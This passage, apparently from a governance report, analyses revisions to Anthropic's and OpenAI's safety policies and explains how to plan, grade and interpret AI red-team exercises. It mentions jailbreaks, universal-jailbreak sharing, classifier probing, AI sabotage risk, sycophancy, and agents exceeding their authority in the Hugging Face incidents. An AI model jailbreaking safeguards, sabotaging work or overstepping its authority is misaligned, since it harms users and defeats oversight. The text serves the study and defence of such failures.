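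Version 2.2, for example, changed a single footnote. It took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect against a skilled engineer at the company who decided, with no government involved, to steal the weights. This loosened the standard, although Anthropic called it "a minor revision".

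Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It worried about biological misuse mainly if many people had a model without guardrails, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft was. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. In AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

These are reasonable arguments about which danger is more likely. They are less useful for judging how bad a theft would be, because one insider who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also matters, because Anthropic was about to declare that it met the ASL-3 standard when the new footnote made the standard easier to meet. The changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the wider standard.

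### From the 2023 promise to version 2.2

Anthropic originally promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind its models. It reaffirmed this in October 2024, when it introduced version 2.0 of its policy while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. But it changed many of the rules that determined when the promise would apply.

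Lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six plainly loosened the policy. So did a change to the rule on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In the first RSP, reaching that threshold automatically triggered stronger protections. In version 2.0 it only prompted more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed the abilities it had first described called for ASL-3. Anthropic also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development.

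When Anthropic published version 2.0, it disclosed four lapses under the first RSP. Two were the late tests and the missing safety buffer described earlier. In a third, it replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without first amending the policy, as one reading required. In the same revision, Anthropic relaxed or removed the rules involved in these three lapses by doubling the interval between tests, dropping the fixed buffer and no longer naming tests in advance.

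Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Some of the old rules probably were badly designed, since a three-month deadline that forces staff to run poor tests does little for safety. But a company that relaxes the rules it has broken will look more compliant the next year without being more careful, so a compliance record is informative only when read alongside changes to the rules.

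In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That promise would have required it to define tests for ASL-4 by the time it built its first ASL-3 model, which it released less than two months later. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into levels, so the promise added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

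This was a loosening, but in the same version Anthropic also planned for more capable models by adding a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splitting its AI research threshold in two. It was less specific about safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic still wrote only that it expected the state-programme threshold to require ASL-4 and would explain later what that involved. It did promise to describe the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

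Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that it had dropped the promise. But its updates page summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the new thresholds and the new undertaking, but not the dropped promise. Anyone who read just that page would have thought Anthropic had only added to the policy.

### Version 3.0

The largest loosening came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and made its duties to hold back depend on what competitors do. Version 2.2 had already let Anthropic use other measures temporarily if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, but those measures had to bring the risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did.

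Version 3.0 also tightened the policy in some respects by introducing the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic announced the change openly, and Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the revision's main critics, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the new rule meant Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. But under Appendix A of the current text, Anthropic may be free to continue even if no rival has released anything.

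The timing suggests that the old rules were about to become burdensome. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Reaching it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Anthropic also first had Mythos-class models in February, as Amodei disclosed in October in a reply that thezvi reproduces.

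This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy so it could release Mythos. The company kept those models from general release until June while it prepared stronger protections against cyberattacks. The Indian Express reported that, on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its usage policies. That coincidence is probably less important, because the dispute concerned military uses of Claude, which the RSP does not govern.

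### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times by July 2026, and some of these changes are hard to classify. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others doubling the progress itself. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified the threshold in its own favour by choosing the second meaning, which is harder to reach. It wrote on its updates page that this did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

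In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons. Originally, a model had to give significant help to attackers such as an expert-backed team, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now it has to substitute for a scarce specialist, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Two invented models show that the threshold moved in both directions:

- Model A greatly speeds up an expert team working on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but it can't replace the specialist the team lacks. It could have met the old threshold and does not meet the new one.
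- Model B replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19. It meets only the new threshold.

Anthropic made this change on 26 May. In June it decided, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the original wording would have led to a different decision. Anthropic explained only that the new definition would "better track the threat model of concern", and didn't say which models would be treated differently.

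Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the automated-research threshold by 15 July. Under this version, steady progress no longer counts toward the threshold, however fast it is. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives reason to expect continued steady progress rather than runaway acceleration. That fits the threshold's purpose, but fast, steady progress would still leave the company less time to prepare safeguards.

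Other parts of the new definition make the threshold easier to meet. The original wording was about what "a model" could do, whereas Anthropic can now consider its overall pace and progress it expects but has not yet seen. Its November 2026 finding relied on both, so it would have been harder to justify under version 3.0.

Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic changed which internal models its Risk Reports must cover, and no changelog entry spells this out. Version 3.0 required reports to cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.4 instead requires them to cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than models covered by a previous Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic covers a powerful internal model in one report and then builds another that is equally risky. If neither is public by the next report, the old wording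 would have required Anthropic to cover the new model, but the current wording does not.

The table labels the main changes.

| Version | Change | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full tests instead of three | Loosening | Anthropic may go longer without testing |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Tightening | Another capability can trigger safeguards |
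| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | Anthropic may reach a level before defining tests for the next |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Loosening | The standard covers fewer possible thieves |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Duties to hold back depend on competitors | Loosening | Anthropic may continue in cases where it once had to stop |
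| 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmap | Tightening | Anthropic must publish more, and on a schedule |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress, not productivity | Clarifying | The old text allowed both readings; Anthropic chose the looser one |
| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause even if no clause requires it | Clarifying | It was always free to do so |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightening | Management no longer controls this alone |
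| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the novel-weapons threshold | Mixed | Models A and B get opposite results |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold requires signs of further acceleration, but can be met by forecast | Mixed | Steady progress no longer counts; expected progress does |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Loosening | Fewer people can notice a problem |
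| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it made each redaction | Tightening | This had been its practice but not a rule |

Since February 2026, most of the tightening has concerned reports and reviews. The largest loosening concerned when Anthropic must stop.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause and its planned rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, published ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, contains the adjustment clause mentioned earlier. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce any adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

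The clause allows OpenAI to relax requirements that it would otherwise have to meet. Its conditions make it narrower than Anthropic's change, since a rival must have released or developed such a system, whereas Anthropic's duties can lapse because it lacks information about its competitors. But even weak safeguards may make OpenAI more protective than a careless rival, such as one with no biological-weapons filter. In that case the public would depend on OpenAI's judgement that overall risk had not increased.

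In August 2026, after its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the framework's Critical level when it rated GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early October. Until the new text is out, nobody can say whether it tightens or loosens the rules.

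Readers can still save a copy of the April 2025 text to compare with the new version when it appears. They should check whether OpenAI has kept the duty to halt development at Critical and the conditions on the adjustment clause. They should also look for limits on how models behave, since the incidents that led to the rewrite involved agents exceeding their authority. Changes to the cybersecurity category deserve particular attention because OpenAI began the rewrite just as it was dealing with its first Critical rating in that category.

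### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, which is the collective action problem described earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated for the change, accepts that a unilateral pause could be worthwhile in some circumstances, but he thinks they are hard to specify in advance. In his view, a company that paused today might seem to be raising a false alarm and would give its competitors an advantage.

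In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote of the harmful unilateral pause that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule to prepare for a problem it expected. Changing a rule before a crisis is more honest than breaking it during one, and the early change gave outsiders time to object. But Anthropic also gave up the rule without ever having shown that following it would be harmful.

The collective action argument can also count against the revision, because companies can only escape a race if they believe one another's promises to slow down. thezvi argues that by going back on its word, Anthropic made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. For example, one duty in Appendix A requires strong evidence about every competitor's safety measures. A competitor with a similar rule would now have to decide how far to believe Anthropic.

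A second argument for the change is that nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to justify automatic consequences. But the precautionary rule in version 2.2, which Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, called for more protection when risks were poorly measured. The argument is therefore about cost, since that protection might become extremely expensive or impossible to provide.

The new approach may nevertheless produce more honest reporting. If declaring a threshold met would stop the company's work, its leaders have a strong reason to conclude that the evidence falls short. Version 3.4 makes it easier for them to admit that a threshold has been met, as they did in November 2026.

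Karnofsky also believes it was a mistake to rely on specific commitments, and prefers ambitious goals that the company can achieve. He acknowledges that the reports and roadmaps could become perfunctory, but expects comparisons between companies to improve them. The early record partly supports him. Anthropic completed two Roadmap goals by 2 April 2026, although one was only to launch some research projects. It finished its internal red-teaming goal almost three months early, having expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, according to Anthropic's archive of former goals. But it delayed one goal and retired another, as described earlier.

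Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will act as a "forcing function", a deadline or demand that gets difficult work done, and says the RSP has succeeded in this way before. The best example is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic developed under a policy that could have stopped it from releasing a model without them. The Roadmap's public goals may also motivate staff, but Anthropic can miss them and still release a model. ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence for the new approach than it first appears.

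The critics' central complaint, made by Mowshowitz and by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is that people treated the earlier text as a promise. Mowshowitz writes that many of them relied on it when making important decisions, and calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Like his remark about flexibility, this description fits the safeguards better than the procedures.

Anthropic's own wording supports the critics. In May 2025 it still called the RSP a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" and hoped that other companies would copy the policy and regulators would learn from it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the outside research organisation GovAI, also reads the old text as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind became a foundation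 for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the policy did influence others as Anthropic had hoped.

The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic can fairly reply that the policy was always open to revision, but a revisable promise can still invite people to rely on it, particularly when the company presents that promise as a reason to trust the company. Although Anthropic was free to change the policy, it could not expect to keep all the trust that the old version had earned.

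### Amodei's defence

Amodei answered some of this criticism in October 2026, in his reply to Nathan Calvin, who had included version 3.0 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. thezvi summarises his defence of the RSP changes as an appeal to necessary flexibility. Most of Amodei's reply was about the company's conduct. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic business, such as biological-weapons filters so strict that competitors advertise their more permissive models to scientists. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) also highlights Anthropic's decisions to hold Mythos back for four months and to refuse sales to companies controlled from China.

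The Mythos delay is the most relevant of these, because it came after version 3.0 removed the unconditional duty to hold models back. It is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay a valuable product when no rule forces it to. But Amodei also wrote that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead, and waiting is easier for a company that is ahead. The old promise mattered most for times when Anthropic was level with its rivals or behind them, and the delay provides no evidence about what it would do then.

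The delay to Anthropic's next model closely resembles what its old duty required. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027 to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It plans to wait longer if it judges in January that the improvements are insufficient, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

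Amodei also wants legislation that would let authorities block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities. This fits Anthropic's collective action argument, because such a law would also apply to its competitors. For now, though, the delay depends on Anthropic's own plans, and version 3.4 does not require the company to publish the standard it will use in January to decide whether to begin.

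## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Official definitions of red-teaming disagree, so anyone planning an exercise or reading about one has to find out which sense the organisers meant. The best-known definition for AI is in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find faults in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. It added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this work, which left room for testing without an adversary. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the order's first sentence but omits adversarial methods. However, NIST's security definition, mentioned earlier, describes a red team as a group that simulates attacks.

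Companies use "red-teaming" more loosely. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023) reported that in AI the term had come to include any programme that lets users see which prompts produce bad outputs. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team spends much of its time on capability evaluations. In October 2024, according to Mint, the team ran thousands of tests of a new model's ability to perform dangerous tasks. IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* asked NIST to distinguish between the many activities that practitioners were calling by the same name.

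Suppose a hospital group wants to offer patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. Twenty pharmacists spend a day working through a list of drugs, asking the chatbot what patients usually ask them and noting every dangerous answer. This is red-teaming under the executive order, because it is a structured search for flaws, but not under NIST's security definition, because nobody plays an attacker. If the pharmacists instead try out the chatbot for an hour with no plan, that counts as red-teaming only in the loose industry sense.

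The pharmacists' day is worth doing, whatever it is called. Microsoft's AI red team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* argues that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it. But if a company says only that it did "red-teaming", readers can't tell whether anyone attacked the system.

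### Fixing the harm and the version

Microsoft's testers recommend choosing a harm first and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The choice depends on what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with a basic knowledge of chemistry may not need a weapons test. The same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking, for each area, what the risks are, whom they affect, and who or what poses them. The hospital group might decide to test whether the system gives dangerous answers about doses or discloses one patient's records to another.

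The organisers can give testers a narrow brief or let them explore. A narrow brief keeps the work relevant to the product but limits the findings to harms the organisers already feared. With an open brief, testers may find something new. OpenAI's outside testers discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, which it was never meant to do. But testers with an open brief may also drift towards whatever is easiest. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which testers short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A sensible compromise is to assign most of the hours to named harms and leave the rest for exploration.

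The choice of which model version to test matters as much as the choice of which harm to test for. Testing an early version reveals problems while the developer still has time to change course, but later training may make the findings obsolete. A version close to release is more like what customers will use, but it leaves less time for fixes.

Testers can attack the model alone or the whole product. Testing the model alone is simpler, and the results may apply to several products built on it. But Microsoft's team found a serious weakness in a video-processing application, caused by an outdated software component outside the AI model. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red-teaming still concentrates on models. The hospital group should test the whole product, because the patient records are in a database outside the model.

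### Choosing the team and its access

A company's own staff know the system, can start early and don't raise confidentiality problems, but they are testing their employer's product. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) lists further criticisms of in-house teams: they may know too much about the system to test it blind, they tend to use the developer's categories of harm, and their members may be too alike. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to make that happen.

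Outside testers bring independence and knowledge the company lacks, such as regional politics or medicine. But they can have their own interests, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access to a model may give a tester an unfair advantage in research or business. They recommend using insiders first to find promising areas, then outsiders to refine or widen the search.

The right mix of expertise depends on the harm being tested for. OpenAI gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The choice of languages matters too. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety behaviour trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Its testers did not assume this would hold for languages with less training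 data.

The next decision is what the team may touch. The first three rows of the table draw on the comparison by Ahmad and colleagues.

| Access | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Testers face everything a customer faces, including monitoring and enforcement | Users already have the product, so findings come too late to prevent harm before release |
| Pre-release version with safeguards | The developer can still repair flaws before release | Some monitoring and enforcement may be missing |
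| Version with safeguards off | It reveals what the model would do if the safeguards failed | It does not represent the product, and preparing it takes extra technical work |
| Model internals | Testers can use methods that compute attacks from the model itself, as a thief with the weights could | Such methods are expensive, and few real attackers have this access |

The organisers should give testers the same kind of access as the attacker they are worried about. A dishonest patient would have only the hospital's chat window, so it is best to test a version close to the final product. A frontier developer worried about theft of its weights needs testers with deeper access. Even then, elaborate methods are not always the strongest, since Microsoft's team found that simple ones often worked as well or better.

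The interface testers use also affects the results. Testers who use the product's own screen will behave more like customers. A programming interface (API) lets them automate their attempts, and a specialised platform can show several answers side by side.

### Time, money and a definition of success

Time limits vary widely. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. A short exercise is affordable and easy to repeat, but a long one lets testers follow up odd results and attempt harms that take many steps. The budget should also cover grading, repairs and a second round, since a team that spends everything on the first round can't check whether its repairs worked.

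Before anyone starts, the organisers should write down what would count as success, because finding a flaw is a success for the red team but not for the product. Feffer and colleagues suggest setting a threshold of acceptable risk and a standard of comparison in advance. The hospital group could decide that a single disclosure of another patient's records will stop the launch, and that dangerous answers about doses must be rarer than in its current telephone service.

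An absolute limit such as "no disclosures" is easy to apply and suits severe harms. A maximum failure rate is more reasonable for a system that will always make some mistakes, but estimating the rate takes many more attempts. In either case, setting the limit in advance makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that an awkward result was acceptable.

### Recording and grading the attempts

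Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record each prompt with the answer it produced, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasoning behind that level. A fixed format makes it easier to reuse the attempts in later tests. Free-form notes suit long conversations and agents that use other software, where a single exchange may not show what went wrong. Testers should also log failed attempts, so that readers can tell a weakness that appeared on the first try from one that took a thousand tries.

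The same prompt can produce different answers, so one harmless reply proves little. When Microsoft's team examined an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

Graders then decide which answers were harmful. Software can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Microsoft's testers find that language models do well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but the testers rely on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Automated graders also make mistakes that change conclusions. In one set of jailbreak tests by OpenAI (2025), Anthropic's Claude models seemed weaker than OpenAI's o3, but about equal once the testers allowed for grading errors. It is therefore worth having people check a sample of the automated grades, including some answers graded harmless.

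Some answers will fall outside the existing rules. GPT-4o's imitation of voices, for example, could help a fraudster, and it was also not how the product was supposed to sound. When this happens, OpenAI's staff have to write a new policy or change the behaviour they want from the model.

### What the work does to people

Testers and graders may spend their days reading about violence or abuse, and testers also have to think like the people who commit it. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, especially for members of marginalised groups, who may be reading attacks on people like themselves. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Microsoft's team adds that testers need a way to disengage.

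Automation can reduce testers' exposure to harmful content by filtering out material that nobody needs to read, but it cannot remove it completely because some judgements depend on a human reaction. Microsoft's testers, for example, ask whether an answer makes them uncomfortable. Microsoft's team has also studied how chatbots reply to users who are grieving or express an intent to harm themselves, and is writing guidelines for such work with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

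Organisers have to plan this protection before recruiting. An employee can ask a manager for a different task, but a crowd worker paid by the piece may lose income by stopping. Paying for the whole session, whether or not the person finishes it, lets them stop without losing that income. The risk manager in the interview study mentioned earlier likened red-teaming to content moderation, a job with much the same exposure.

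### Reporting, repair and retesting

A full report helps the people who must repair the system and lets others judge the work, but attackers can also learn something new from it. The usual solution is to write two reports, a detailed one for those who need it and a public one that leaves out the dangerous details. Feffer and colleagues recommend that the public report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system went through. They also want developers to name important risks that nobody examined.

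Each finding needs an owner and a deadline for fixing it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This separation keeps testers from going easy on their own fixes, but a finding can get lost between the two groups. Companies can also be slow to act on findings from outsiders. Feffer and colleagues cite researchers who told OpenAI about a flaw that made ChatGPT reveal training data, then published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI made changes only after publication.

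A retest can repeat the old attempts or look for new ones. Repeating them takes little effort and shows whether a particular repair worked. After testers found gaps in DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like theirs and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote each one. But a developer can fix the response to every known prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place, and a repair can create a new fault. Microsoft therefore put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. For a serious harm, it makes sense to repeat old attempts and look for new ones, and to include some testers in the last round who have not seen the earlier results.

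### Who does the attacking

Organisers can draw on six main kinds of attacker.

| Form | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Harms that only a specialist would recognise | They are scarce, and the choice of experts shapes what they find |
| Crowd workers | Many attempts by varied people | They have little time and often can't judge technical answers |
| Paid bounties | Flaws in a safeguard that the staff have missed | Participants choose which targets are worth their effort |
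| Automated attackers | Volume, and repeating a test after every change | They depend on the quality of their instructions and graders |
| Government institutes | Tests by people with no product to sell | Where no law gives them access, the developer has to agree |
| Rival laboratories | Tests by people who build similar systems | They have a commercial interest and know the other system less well |

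Crowd workers can produce a large number of attacks. One early Anthropic exercise yielded 38,961, which the company published so that others could test their models. Feffer and colleagues never saw an exercise that gave a crowd plenty of time and open instructions and also had experts assess the results. Together, the two groups might find a wider range of harms than either would alone.

Microsoft had too many products to red-team by hand, so it moved from fully manual work to operations supported by PyRIT, its free software for generating and scoring attacks. If Anthropic's automated system matches its bounty participants, as the company judged in October 2026, bounties may become more useful for checking automated testing than as the main source of findings. People still have to choose which harms to test for and recognise kinds of failure that nobody has described before.

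Government institutes have tested frontier models since at least 2024, when Mint reported that the British and American institutes had examined the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements with each company. In the 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, the UK institute used a version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which an ordinary customer could not have done. OpenAI's cooperation therefore made the tests more informative, though it also gave the company some control over them.

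### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could finish its tests. The companies called this an alignment evaluation, but it counts as red-teaming under the executive order's definition, and the jailbreak tests would count under a stricter one.

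In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a Claude model to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. A second automated tester, which chose its own lines of attack, ran 50 investigations of about half an hour each on every model. The researchers found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users too readily.

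OpenAI found the Claude models very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

Neither company presented these results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is partly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the conversations. A Claude model also did most of the grading, usually without being told which model it was assessing. OpenAI reused some conversations that its testers had developed against its own models, so those conversations could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

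Rivals have the skill to find each other's faults and a commercial reason to look hard. But they may also be polite, since each knows the other is testing its models at the same time. In this exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. They tested only models that customers were already using, so the exercise could not have prevented a bad release. OpenAI hoped it would set an example for the industry. Bowman and colleagues were glad to have taken part but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would have a wider effect.

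### The charge of "security theater"

Critics often call AI red-teaming "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. The charge comes from Feffer and colleagues, who reviewed six exercises from public reports and classified 104 research papers. The exercises were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

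The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some organisers tested once and others ran several rounds. One exercise covered risks to national security, while others covered "harmful" behaviour in general. Organisers published specific examples of their findings for only three of the exercises, and did not give the full cost of any. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision against release, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems adequately.

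Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues think this imbalance takes attention away from the clearer harms. Their division is debatable, because they class instructions for building a bomb as a disputed harm.

Their criticism is limited to the habit of offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety, which they call close to theater. They accept that companies may do good work in private, and they found that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. To address the problem, they propose public guidelines, minimum standards for reports, and a list of questions for before, during and after an exercise. Several of those questions appear in the steps above.

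Practitioners concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming is not a complete solution and needs thresholds set by outsiders, along with accountability for the risks it uncovers. Microsoft's testers reply to the sceptics that red-teaming was never meant to prove a system safe. They say it finds harms that no benchmark yet covers, and that repeated rounds make attacks more expensive. This is a good defence of the practice, but a weaker one of companies that tell the public only "we red-teamed it", which were the critics' main target. The two sides disagree less about standards than it seems. Microsoft's testers want clearer ways to communicate findings, though they worry about rigid frameworks, and according to Feffer and colleagues even companies with experience of red-teaming asked NIST for concrete guidance.

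Reporting by the largest developers has improved in some respects since 2024. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI disclosed how many biology experts took part, how long each spent, which version they used and what they found wrong with it. Anthropic's published sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2, described above, included the number of scenarios and the rates for two earlier models. These details meet part of the minimum that Feffer and colleagues asked for. But both companies publish unusually long accounts, and only a repeat of the survey would show whether the rest of the industry has followed.

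Test results can now also stop a release, which had not happened in any of the six cases. As described earlier, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Whether those tests were red-teaming depends on the definition.

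## Judging what a red-team result shows

One recorded case of a red team getting a system to do something forbidden proves that the system can fail, provided the graders judged the case correctly. A red team that finds no failures proves much less, because the system may still fail under an attack nobody tried. Capability tests have the same asymmetry, as described earlier. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much a clean red-team result leaves uncertain.

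### Three thousand attempts without a success

Suppose the hospital group's testers try 3,000 times to get another patient's records out of the chatbot and fail every time. Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^3000. This chance shrinks as p grows, falling to 5% when p is about 0.001, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the bound at about 3/n after n attempts without a success.

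Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 disclosures if people made 100,000 real attempts on the product. The true number may be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate that fits the test results reasonably well. To lower the bound to one success in 100,000 attempts, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, which is hardly possible by hand.

If one of the 3,000 attempts had worked, the upper bound would have been about 0.16% instead of 0.10%, so the two results give similar estimates of how often the system fails. Managers would probably still react to them very differently, and with good reason, because a success gives them a fault to repair.

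### When attackers learn and share

The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true in red-teaming. If 30 testers each have one idea and try 100 variations of it, the variations may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, the 3,000 attempts amount to only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is close to 10%, about a hundred times higher than for 3,000 independent attempts. A report that gives only the number of attempts can therefore make a narrow search look thorough.

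Attackers also learn about a system from each refusal, so their success rate in the first week of testing may be a poor guide to their rate in the tenth. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes this kind of improvement among government testers. They could refine their attacks when Anthropic showed them its classifiers' scores for their attempts, and working with the company over a long period helped them find more complex vulnerabilities.

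Sharing a successful attack makes the biggest difference to the number of failures. Suppose the first success comes at the 1,000th real attempt and the attacker posts the method online. If half of the remaining 99,000 attempts copy it and half of the copies work, the copies cause 24,750 failures, compared with about 100 in total without sharing. A universal jailbreak makes this more likely. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, only one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak in a challenge on Anthropic's classifiers with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat exchanges. Even one such team could lead to many failures if it shared its method.

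Developers can also learn from the posted method. If they notice it, they can block it and suspend the accounts that used it, so the number of successes may stop growing within hours. They can do this only if they monitor the system and can still change it, and a company that has released a model's weights can't make everyone install the fix.

The 0.1% bound therefore applies only to attackers who know as much as the testers did and try the same kinds of thing.

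### Per attempt, per attacker, per task and per system

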